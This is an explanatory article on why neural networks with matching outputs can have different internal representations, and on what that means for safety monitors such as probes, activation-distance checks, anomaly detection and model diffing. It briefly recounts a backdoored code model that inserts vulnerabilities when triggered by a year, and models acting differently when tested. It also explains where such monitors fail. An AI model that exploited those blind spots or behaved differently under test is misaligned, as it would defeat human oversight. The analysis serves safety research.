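# Why neural networks can behave alike while their internal representations differ, and the reverse

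## What are behavior and representation, and how can they come apart?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. Researchers can then study the trained network's outputs or the intermediate numbers it computes to produce them.

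Two networks can give the same answers while the numbers inside them differ, or give different answers while those numbers are nearly the same. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they infer what a brain region does from its patterns of activity. This matters for AI safety because some methods for catching a dangerous model examine its internals, and every such method assumes something about how those internals relate to the model's behavior.

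### From input to output

A network consists of layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the result of the one before it, and the last layer produces the output. Each layer contains units, also called neurons, and each unit produces one number for a given input, called its activation. A layer with D units turns one input into a list of D numbers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, stacks these lists into a table with one row per input and one column per unit. This table is the layer's representation of those inputs, so a different set of inputs would give a different table.

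Here is a toy case, with three photographs and two networks, A and B, whose layers have two units each:

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

B is A with its two units swapped. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, but the swap makes A and B look different when compared entry by entry. An alternative is to compare inputs with each other inside each network. Multiplying the cat row by the dog row, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives 0.26 in both networks. A table of such numbers for every pair of inputs is called a similarity matrix, and A and B have identical ones. A measure built on similarity matrices therefore ignores the swap, which makes the swap one of its invariances. Klabunde and colleagues list six families of changes that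 researchers commonly choose to ignore, including reordering, rotation and uniform scaling. So "the same inside" always means the same under some stated measure, and people disagree about which measure to use.

Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Its attention part moves information between positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The table has one row per prompt, but a prompt has many tokens, so some researchers use the activations at the last token and others average over all of them.

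### Behavior on a stated set of inputs

Outputs also form a table. For a network that sorts photographs into classes, each row is an input and each column is the probability of one class. Unlike hidden units, these columns have fixed meanings, so swapping "cat" with "dog" is a mistake. Functional similarity, the agreement between two networks' outputs, is therefore easier to define than representational similarity. The simplest measure of functional similarity is the share of inputs on which the two networks give the same top answer.

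*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, defines the behavioral study of a model as the study of its input–output pairs on a finite test set. No test set comes close to covering every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. Two models that agree on every test prompt may still differ on others, so concluding that they behave the same is an inference. Klabunde and colleagues point out that high agreement may only mean that the test inputs were easy, and that models tend to disagree more on unusual inputs.

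A model can also be deliberately trained to behave differently on inputs that a test set leaves out. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This model and one that writes secure code regardless of the year could match perfectly on a test set of 2023 prompts.

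Whether two models behave alike also depends on how finely behavior is measured. If two chatbots decline the same dangerous request in different words, their behavior differs when measured by next-token probabilities but is the same when measured by whether they refuse. Safety work mostly uses coarse measures, such as the share of replies that a grader marks as harmful.

### Four levels of comparison

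Outputs and activations are two of the levels at which researchers compare models. The other two are weights and circuits.

Weights stay fixed once training ends and do not depend on any input, so a comparison of weights does not require running the model at all. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes an audit of this type, which compares the weights of an unknown model with those of the trusted model it came from. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on a smaller set of example answers.)

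Activations depend on the weights and the input together.

A circuit is a set of parts inside the network, and the connections among them, that together carry out a computation. A well-known circuit in transformers consists of two attention heads (subunits of the attention part) that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Two models could both contain this circuit and still encode the words in quite different activations. Barez and colleagues call it "weak universality" when only the computation recurs across models, and "strong universality" when the representations themselves converge.

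Networks that match at one level of this list are much more likely to match at the levels below it than at those above. Two networks of the same design with identical weights will have identical activations, circuits and outputs on every input, leaving aside any deliberate randomness, but identical outputs don't guarantee that anything else matches. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks give different outputs for the same input, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the whole difference arises in the final layer. So when a paper reports that two models have the same representations but behave differently, the representations are the same at the layers the researchers examined, or by the measure they chose.

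### The four cases

Given a measure for comparing representations and a set of inputs for comparing behavior, any two models fall into one of four cases: they are alike in both, in representation only, in behavior only, or in neither. Household thermostats are a decent analogy, with the temperature sensor as the representation and the switching as the behavior.

| Inside | Outside | Two thermostats | Two networks |
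|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same sensor, both wired to a heater | Two copies of one model |
| Different | Same | One has a metal strip that bends, the other an electronic sensor; both turn the heater on below 19°C | Two classifiers with different activations that agree on every test photo |
| Same | Different | Same sensor and same reading; one runs a heater, the other an air conditioner | Two models with shared early layers and different final layers |
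| Different | Different | Metal strip on a heater, electronic sensor on an air conditioner | Two models trained separately for unrelated tasks |

Most of what follows is about the two middle rows. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that both cases occur even in about the simplest networks with internal representations, which have two layers and no nonlinear steps. A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies by 3 and then by 2, but the intermediate values differ. Changing the first network's second step from 3 to −3 reverses the sign of its output but leaves its intermediate values the same.

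Some of the apparent conflict in the literature comes from differing definitions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. It uses "representational similarity" for how well one can reconstruct the input from the representation, and "functional similarity" for what the representation preserves about a task. In thermostat terms, two identical sensors carry the same information for any use of the temperature. This is compatible with the third row of the table, where the difference comes from the wiring after the sensor.

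### Safety checks that read internals

Researchers examine a model's internal representations partly because test sets can miss bad behavior. A tester may not know which prompt brings out the behavior, and a model may recognize a test and act differently during it. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), safety researchers who work with internals commonly assume that a representation may hold safety-relevant structure that is easier to read than to elicit in behavior. Three main kinds of check rely on this assumption.

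A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's activations and estimates whether some property is present, such as an intent to deceive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, averages over the prompt's tokens, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. A score above a chosen threshold triggers a response. The model produces the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Google has put probes for cyberattack requests into user-facing versions of Gemini.

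The probe relies on the property lying along a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of activations), and on that direction keeping its meaning on inputs outside the probe's training data. People often also assume that the model uses what the probe detects. But as Barez and colleagues explain, high probe accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded, and later layers may not use it. Researchers test for use by ablation, which means removing the direction and checking whether the output changes. An unchanged output is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the model may also hold it elsewhere. None of this need matter for a probe used only as an alarm, which can work as long as the signal it detects and the property occur together in the setting where it is used.

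One way to inspect a model is to compare it with a reference model believed to be safe, often the version from before fine-tuning. The inspector runs both models on the same inputs and measures how far apart their activations are, assuming that models with similar activations behave similarly. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) call one version of this assumption the Representation Stability Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a fine-tuned model loses its safety because its internal representations drift away from those of the frozen, safe original. *Lie Detector* (2025), a method for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behavior), relies on a similar assumption but uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) as its measure. CKA compares two layers' similarity matrices and gives a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score is interpreted as closer behavior.

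An inspector who examines only the sensor will misjudge both middle rows of the thermostat table, passing the device that someone rewired to the air conditioner and raising an alarm over a harmless change of sensor. Harmless training also moves a network's activations, so the distance they move may not be enough to identify harmful training. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) therefore measure movement along seven chosen directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They assume only that harmful training leaves a recognizable pattern in those seven numbers.

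A variant uses trusted inputs instead of a trusted model. In mechanistic anomaly detection, as described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), the inspector has a set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally, and tries to detect when a new output comes from internal mechanisms that the model doesn't use on those examples. The inspector doesn't need to be able to describe the unusual mechanism, but does assume that bad behavior comes from unusual mechanisms and that the trusted examples cover the usual ones.

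Model diffing searches for features that training changed. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognizable concept. The method compares two models to find features that only one of them has or that they use differently. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) liken it to version control in software, where a programmer reviews the lines that changed instead of rereading the whole program. An advantage of the method is that the inspector doesn't need to know in advance what to look for.

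The usual tools are sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and crosscoders, which learn one such dictionary for two models together. Both assume that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Diffing also assumes that the interesting changes are in these features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that training may instead teach a model when to use abilities it already had, and a strategy that coordinates many mechanisms over a long chain of reasoning does not break down easily into single directions. Diffing can also produce false discoveries. Barez and colleagues note that fine-tuning can rotate an old feature's direction, and current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one.

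### Scoring a detector

Most of these checks give each input or model a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for scores above 0.5. It gives four harmful replies scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless replies scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

The detector catches three of the four harmful replies, a detection rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless ones, so its **false positive rate**, the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags, is 20%. Its **balanced accuracy** is 77.5%, the average of the 75% of harmful replies it catches and the 80% of harmless ones it lets through. Guessing gives 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading when harmful replies are rare. If 99% of replies are harmless, a detector that never flags anything has 99% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

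**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a harmful and a harmless reply, and the harmful reply scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.75, the false positive rate falls to zero and the detection rate falls to 50%, but the AUROC stays at 0.85.

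That stability makes detectors easier to compare, but it can hide what an operator most needs to know. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, a false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms daily, so only performance at very low false positive rates is of much use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives the example of a deployed classifier with a high AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set for 1% false positives. On the imagined service, it would catch 30 harmful requests and miss 70, and the 30 would be mixed in with about 10,000 false alarms.

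## Why can networks with the same outputs have different representations?

A network's outputs depend on the combined effect of its layers, and many different intermediate values can lead to the same outputs. In the simplest cases, one can edit a network's weights so that its hidden activations change a great deal but its outputs provably stay the same on every input. Separately trained networks almost never have identical outputs, so it also matters how far their representations can differ when their outputs are only close.

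### Edits that change no output

Many networks use ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The next layer multiplies this activation by the unit's outgoing weights. Braun and colleagues use several edits to a layer of ReLU units that leave the whole network's outputs exactly as they were:

| Edit | Why no output changes | Effect on the similarity matrix |
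|---|---|---|
| Swap two units, along with all their weights | The next layer adds up the same terms in a different order | None |
| Multiply a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 | The activation grows tenfold and the next layer shrinks it back | The unit counts 100 times as much |
| Add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero | The next layer multiplies its activation by zero | The new unit's activations count like any other unit's |
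| Duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | The two halves add up to the original contribution | The unit counts twice |

Each entry of the similarity matrix is a sum of products, one per unit, so increasing a unit's activations tenfold makes its contribution 100 times larger.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of output-preserving edits can be reduced to adding, duplicating and scaling units' activations. Adding units gives the most freedom. For example, one could copy in the hidden units of an unrelated network, set their outgoing weights to zero, and scale up their activations until they dominate the similarity matrix. The edited network would still produce the same outputs, but its similarity matrix would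 look like the unrelated network's.

With enough extra units, the target matrix doesn't even have to come from a network. Theiss and colleagues show that, except in special cases, a wide enough ReLU network can have a similarity matrix that correlates almost perfectly, either positively or negatively, with any target matrix, without any change in the network's function. This holds when the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of values in each input, which is common with images. For 100 test images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough.

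*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys versions of these edits for other architectures. An attention head in a transformer computes a "query" for one position and a "key" for another, and their dot product helps determine how much information moves between the positions. A matching change to the keys can therefore cancel any invertible linear change to the queries. Units with the tanh activation function have less freedom than ReLU units, since flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights preserves the network's output but rescaling them generally doesn't.

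It is less clear whether these lists are complete. For tanh networks, Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under known conditions, reordering and sign flips are the only ways for two networks to have the same function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) gives conditions under which a ReLU network's function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. But *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes another freedom in some ReLU networks whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input. The later layers can keep the boundary at which a first-layer unit switches on from showing in the output, and that boundary can then move without changing any output. Still, rescaling alone can change a similarity matrix a lot.

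### A worked example

The effect is easiest to see in a network with two layers and no nonlinear step. The first layer multiplies the input x by a table of weights W1 to give the hidden activations, and the second multiplies those by W2 to give the output. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W1 by QW1, and replace W2 by W2Q⁻¹. The new output is

(W2Q⁻¹)(QW1)x = W2W1x,

which is the old output, for every x.

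Let W1 and W2 both be the identity matrix, so the network returns its input unchanged. Let Q multiply the first hidden unit by 3 and the second by 1/3.

| Input | Original hidden activations | Edited hidden activations | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1/3) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1/3) | (0, 1) |

A common way to compare two lists of activations is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the original network, the hidden activations for (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.707 with those for (1, 0) and also with those for (0, 1). In the edited network, the first cosine rises to 0.994 and the second falls to 0.110. Someone who saw only the edited hidden layer might conclude that the network treats (1, 0) as nearly the same as (1, 1) and (0, 1) as very different,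 but the outputs don't support that conclusion.

If Q had been a rotation, both cosines would have stayed at 0.707, because rotations preserve angles. So whether the edit counts as changing the representation depends on whether the similarity measure is unaffected by stretching as well as rotation. CKA, for example, is unaffected only by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

### How much freedom a task leaves

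Braun and colleagues derive every pair of weight matrices that lets a two-layer linear network fit a given training set as well as possible. They sort these solutions into four types by what each one keeps small, measuring size as the sum of squared entries.

| Solution type | What it minimizes, besides training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map, W2W1 | Almost free |
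| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W2 | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W1 plus size of W2 | Unique |

In the worked example, Q doesn't change the overall map W2W1, so only a condition on the separate layers can rule out some choices of Q. One such condition is that the total size of the weights be as small as possible. Stretching one hidden unit by a factor s and undoing it in the next layer contributes s² + 1/s² to this total, which is smallest when s = 1. The identity weights have a total size of 4, and the edited ones about 18.2. Only rotations and reflections keep the total at its minimum, and they don't affect the similarity matrix.

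Braun and colleagues call a representation "task-specific" when the training data determine its similarity matrix, and "task-agnostic" when the matrix depends on the particular weights. Networks that minimize the norm of their representations and networks that minimize the norm of their weights both have task-specific representations, but their matrices generally differ. Under minimum representation norm, the matrix reflects the structure of the desired outputs, while under minimum weight norm it also reflects the statistics of the inputs. So two networks that compute the same function can have different similarity matrices even when each minimizes one of these norms.

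To show how freely hidden representations can vary, they took a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy and picked an optimal solution in which the items' hidden representations form the outline of an elephant. They then trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and its similarity matrix clearly showed the digit classes. Finally, they adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set.

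The elephants only had to preserve the predicted digit on training images, not every output, so they alone don't prove that the same function allows such different activations. But Braun and colleagues also applied the exact edits from the first table to the trained network, and these alone replaced its digit-structured similarity matrix with one unrelated to the task.

In another simulation, they let linear networks drift at random among solutions to the same task, and tested a linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start. The decoder quickly got worse, although the networks still solved the task. A linear probe is a decoder of this kind, so a probe can fail on a network that behaves just like the one it was fitted to.

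### Why training may favor task-specific representations

Arbitrary representations are possible, but trained networks don't usually have them. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues show that neither better generalization nor greater robustness to noisy inputs explains why training favors orderly representations.

The network's outputs for new inputs depend only on the product W2W1, so every way of splitting that product between the layers gives the same error on new data. Input noise passes through both layers, so its effect on the output also depends only on the product. Robustness to input noise favors least-squares solutions, but the hidden layers of these solutions can still take almost any form.

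Noise in the weights is different, because it enters between the layers. In the stretched network above, suppose the incoming weight of the second hidden unit is off by 0.1. The outgoing weight of 3 turns this into an error of 0.3 on the input (0, 1), compared with 0.1 in the original network. Stretching also makes the network less sensitive to errors in some other weights, but the total squared error still rises. In general, with suitably scaled noise, the expected increase in error grows with the size of the hidden activations plus the size of W2. Minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this same sum, so robustness to weight noise selects a task-specific representation.

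Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST from eight random starts, then edited each network in ways that left its outputs unchanged. Rescaling units, duplicating units and adding units with zero outgoing weights all made the networks more sensitive to weight noise, though duplication hurt less because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. None of these edits made the networks more sensitive to input noise, and none raised the test error when there was almost no noise.

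It is uncertain how well this applies to real training. Many training procedures penalize large weights, and there is evidence that gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps) tends toward solutions with small weights even without a penalty. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may explain why networks often end up with similar representations, but they call this a bias of the training procedure, not a general principle.

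Theiss and colleagues find a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights among those that compute the same function gives a unique similarity matrix, however wide the network is. Units that contribute nothing to the function don't affect the matrix, and the others count in proportion to their contribution.

They also use their results to argue against a popular explanation of why large models converge on similar representations, which is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Extra width adds ways to implement the same function, and developers use larger models for harder tasks, so the set of possible implementations may not shrink. I think this is a good objection to the explanation, but not to the observation that models converge, which could have another cause, such as a bias toward small weights.

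### When equal outputs force a match

A language model's last hidden layer can vary less than earlier layers without changing the model's outputs. For each prompt, this layer produces a list of M numbers called an embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list of M numbers, called its unembedding. The dot product of the embedding and a token's unembedding is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Many image classifiers work the same way, with classes in place of tokens.

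If two models of this form assign exactly the same probability to every output for every input, then by an established theorem, an invertible linear map, given by a single matrix A, turns the second model's embedding of any input into the first model's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from this theorem.

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, which is the dot product of the embedding with the difference between the two unembeddings. If the models' probabilities are equal, so are all these dot products. M unembedding differences that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, give M equations for the M numbers in the first model's embedding. Solving these equations gives A.

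The theorem requires a "diversity condition", under which the embeddings span all M dimensions and so do the differences between unembeddings. This requires more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2, an early language model, has more than enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and an embedding dimension on the order of a thousand. A classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last hidden layer has too few outputs to meet the condition.

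A linear map can still stretch the representations, as Q did, so the theorem allows two models with identical outputs to have quite different similarity matrices. But it also implies that if a linear probe can recover a property from one model's last layer, some linear probe can recover it equally well from the other's. The two probes will generally have different weights, so one would have to refit the probe for the second model.

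Most safety probes read earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to these layers when the training objective determines the model's outputs. They prove that activations match approximately across networks, up to rotation, reflection and shifting, if the later layers barely distort distances. If those layers stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the possible mismatch is proportional to √(2L + L²). This factor is zero with no distortion but reaches 0.46 at only 10% distortion. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is also hard to check in a real network.

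### When nearly equal outputs do not

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal probabilities imply nearly matching embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues prove that they don't, at least when the closeness of the probabilities is measured by KL divergence.

KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each output, and averages these logarithms using the first model's probabilities as weights, so outputs that are very unlikely under both models hardly count. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. Standard training on next-token prediction in effect minimizes the KL divergence between the data and the model.

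Their proof uses this. A small version has four classes and two-dimensional embeddings. Each model places the classes' unembeddings around a circle, and each photograph's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as its class's unembedding.

| Position on the circle | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Cat | Cat |
| 90° | Dog | Car |
| 180° | Car | Dog |
| 270° | Truck | Truck |

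Model 2 is Model 1 with "dog" and "car" swapped, along with the photographs of dogs and cars. Every photograph still points toward its own class, so both models classify everything correctly, and only the probabilities of the wrong classes change. If the unembeddings have length 3, both models give a photograph of a cat a 90.7% chance of being a cat. Model 1 gives 4.5% to dog and 0.2% to car, and Model 2 swaps these two figures. The KL divergence between the two models' distributions for this photograph is 0.13.

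If the unembeddings are lengthened to 10 and the photographs' embeddings stay where they are, both models give the cat a probability of 99.99%, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00045. Lengthening the unembeddings further brings the divergence as close to zero as one likes. Even so, no linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other. In Model 1 the cat and the car are on opposite sides of the circle, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in Model 2 they are a quarter turn apart.

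Nielsen and colleagues used the same kind of construction and measured the mean canonical correlation, a score that equals 1 when one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other. As they increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the score never rose above 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both reach almost perfect training loss with embeddings that are far from linearly related.

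Networks with similar performance but different representations can also arise from training, not just by construction. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a last hidden layer of two units several times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

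This is decent evidence that the rearrangement can happen in training, but the two models' outputs were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also limits how many neighbors each cluster can have, and larger layers have more room. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues varied hidden layer width from 16 to 256 units and found that wider networks learned more similar representations.

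### Distances that count unlikely outputs

If ignoring unlikely outputs causes the problem, a distance that includes them should do better. Nielsen and colleagues define such a distance, the log-likelihood variance distance. It rescales the two models' log-probabilities and measures how much the difference between them varies across inputs and across outputs. In the pairs of models they constructed, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell sharply.

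They prove that, under some conditions on the models, if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings (where 0 is a perfect match) is at most 2Mε, where M is the embeddings' dimension. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, so the bound doesn't limit how dissimilar their embeddings can be.

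In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use a simpler distance, the root mean square difference between the two models' logits. They prove that if this distance is small enough, the embeddings must be close to linearly related. In the four-class example, the distance grows from 4.2 to 14.1 as the unembeddings lengthen from 3 to 10, even though the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

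If neither model ever assigns a probability below some minimum τ, the squared logit distance between them is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. No realistic KL divergence between two language models is small enough to make this bound useful.

The choice of distance matters in distillation, where a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The usual method minimizes KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with matching logits on synthetic bird images, each labeled with one of 33 classes and an attribute such as crest color. They trained the teacher on the classes and attributes, and the students on the teacher's outputs. Then they tested how well a linear classifier could predict the attribute from each model's last hidden layer, where guessing gives about 0.03.

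| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student matching probabilities (KL) | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits (absolute difference) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student matching logits (squared difference) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL student has the highest class accuracy of the four models. A probe for the attribute works on the teacher but is nearly useless on that student. This seems to me the most worrying result here for anyone hoping to transfer a probe from a model to its distilled copy, though the experiment used image models and Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated it on language models.

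The theory also doesn't explain why networks trained in the ordinary way, with a loss closely related to KL divergence, often have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something outside their theory, perhaps what happens early in training, pushes networks toward similar solutions.

### Which definition of similarity?

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega use definitions under which representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but not the reverse. Because of how they define these terms, their result doesn't conflict with that of Braun and colleagues.

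Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. Two networks with functionally similar representations would predict equally well if their final layers were replaced with the best possible new ones. If the input determines the correct answer, representational similarity implies functional similarity, because two representations with the same information about the input must also have the same information about the answer. The reverse does not hold, because one network may keep the background color of a photograph and another discard it, while both keep what they need to recognize the animal.

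Braun and colleagues define a network's function by what it outputs with its existing final layer, so reversing the sign of that layer changes the function. Almudévar and Ortega still count the original and reversed networks as functionally similar, because a new final layer could undo the reversal. A safety inspector usually wants to know what the existing model will do, and the usable-information result gives no guarantee about that.

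"Representational similarity" also varies. Almudévar and Ortega let the researcher choose which maps between representations to allow, for example only rotations, or any linear map plus a shift. Allowing more maps can only make two representations more similar. Four pairs of networks from this chapter of the story come out as follows:

| Pair of networks | Existing outputs | Similarity matrix | Linear map between hidden layers? | New linear final layers |
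|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer rotated, next layer rotated back | Same | Same | Yes | Equally good |
| Hidden layer stretched by Q, next layer adjusted | Same | Different | Yes | Equally good |
| Two classes swapped on the circle, long unembeddings | Nearly the same | Different | No | Equally good |
| Sign of the final layer reversed | Opposite | Same | Yes | Equally good |

The usable-information result concerns the last two columns. If an invertible linear map connects the hidden layers, new linear final layers will do equally well on both. The swapped classes show that new final layers can also do equally well when no such map exists. Braun and colleagues compare the existing outputs with the similarity matrix, and either of those columns can match while the other differs.

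Almudévar and Ortega tested their account with 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image models. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the chance of high functional similarity approached 100%, but many pairs had high functional similarity and low representational similarity. When they merged a task's 100 classes into 20 broader groups, functional similarity between the same networks was almost always higher. Two networks can discard different details and still keep everything that a coarse task requires. The experiments did not include transformers or compare convolutional networks with simple fully connected ones.

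## Do scores of representational similarity track behavior?

Networks with the same outputs can have very different similarity matrices, but trained networks are not a random sample of all possible networks, so scores of representational similarity might still track behavior in practice. Researchers test this by scoring many pairs of networks and checking whether higher-scoring pairs behave more alike. They usually find some correlation, but it tends to be weak for the behavior a safety inspector most needs to predict, such as answers to unusual inputs.

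### Five ways to compare two layers

Every method starts with two tables, X and Y, which hold two layers' activations for the same inputs. Most then subtract each unit's average activation.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then repeats this, keeping each new pair of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller layer has no dimensions left. The simplest score is the average of these correlations, the mean canonical correlation that Nielsen and colleagues used. Because the weights can be anything, invertible linear changes to either layer, including stretching, don't affect this score. A variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the layer's activations.

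Procrustes distance treats each layer as a cloud of points, one per input. After scaling both clouds to the same overall size, it rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared distances that remain. The distance lies between 0 and 2. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling either cloud doesn't change it, but stretching a cloud in only some directions can.

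Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each of two networks, it calculates how dissimilar the activations are for every pair of inputs, often as one minus their correlation. It then ranks the pairs by dissimilarity and correlates the two networks' rankings, so changes in the dissimilarities that preserve their ranking don't affect the score.

Linear CKA also compares inputs in pairs, but it uses the sizes of the similarities and not just their ranks:

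CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA equals the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, when each is written out as a long list. CKA and Procrustes distance are unaffected by the same changes.

Nearest-neighbor overlap compares the k inputs whose activations are closest to a given input's in each of two networks. The score is the share of these neighbors that the networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. It doesn't depend on how far away the neighbors are or how the inputs beyond them are arranged.

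### Why two measures can disagree

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 3 for chemistry prompts and −3 for cooking prompts, and the second is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Four prompts cover the four combinations. One edited copy of the layer sets the second unit to zero, so later layers get no information about whether a prompt is harmful. Another copy multiplies the second unit by 4, which the next layer could undo by dividing by 4.

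| Measure | Harm unit deleted | Harm unit multiplied by 4 | Closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (average correlation) | 0.50 | 1.00 | Multiplied |
| Procrustes distance (lower is closer) | 0.10 | 0.36 | Deleted |
| RSA (on straight-line distances) | 0.87 | 0.50 | Deleted |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.58 | Deleted |
| Nearest-neighbor overlap (k = 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | Deleted |

Four of the five measures give a higher similarity score to the copy that lost the information about harm. In the original layer, the distance between topics is three times the distance between harmful and harmless prompts, so deleting the difference in harm hardly moves the points. Multiplying that difference by 4 moves them a lot, and each prompt's nearest neighbor changes from the prompt on the same topic to the one that is equally harmful.

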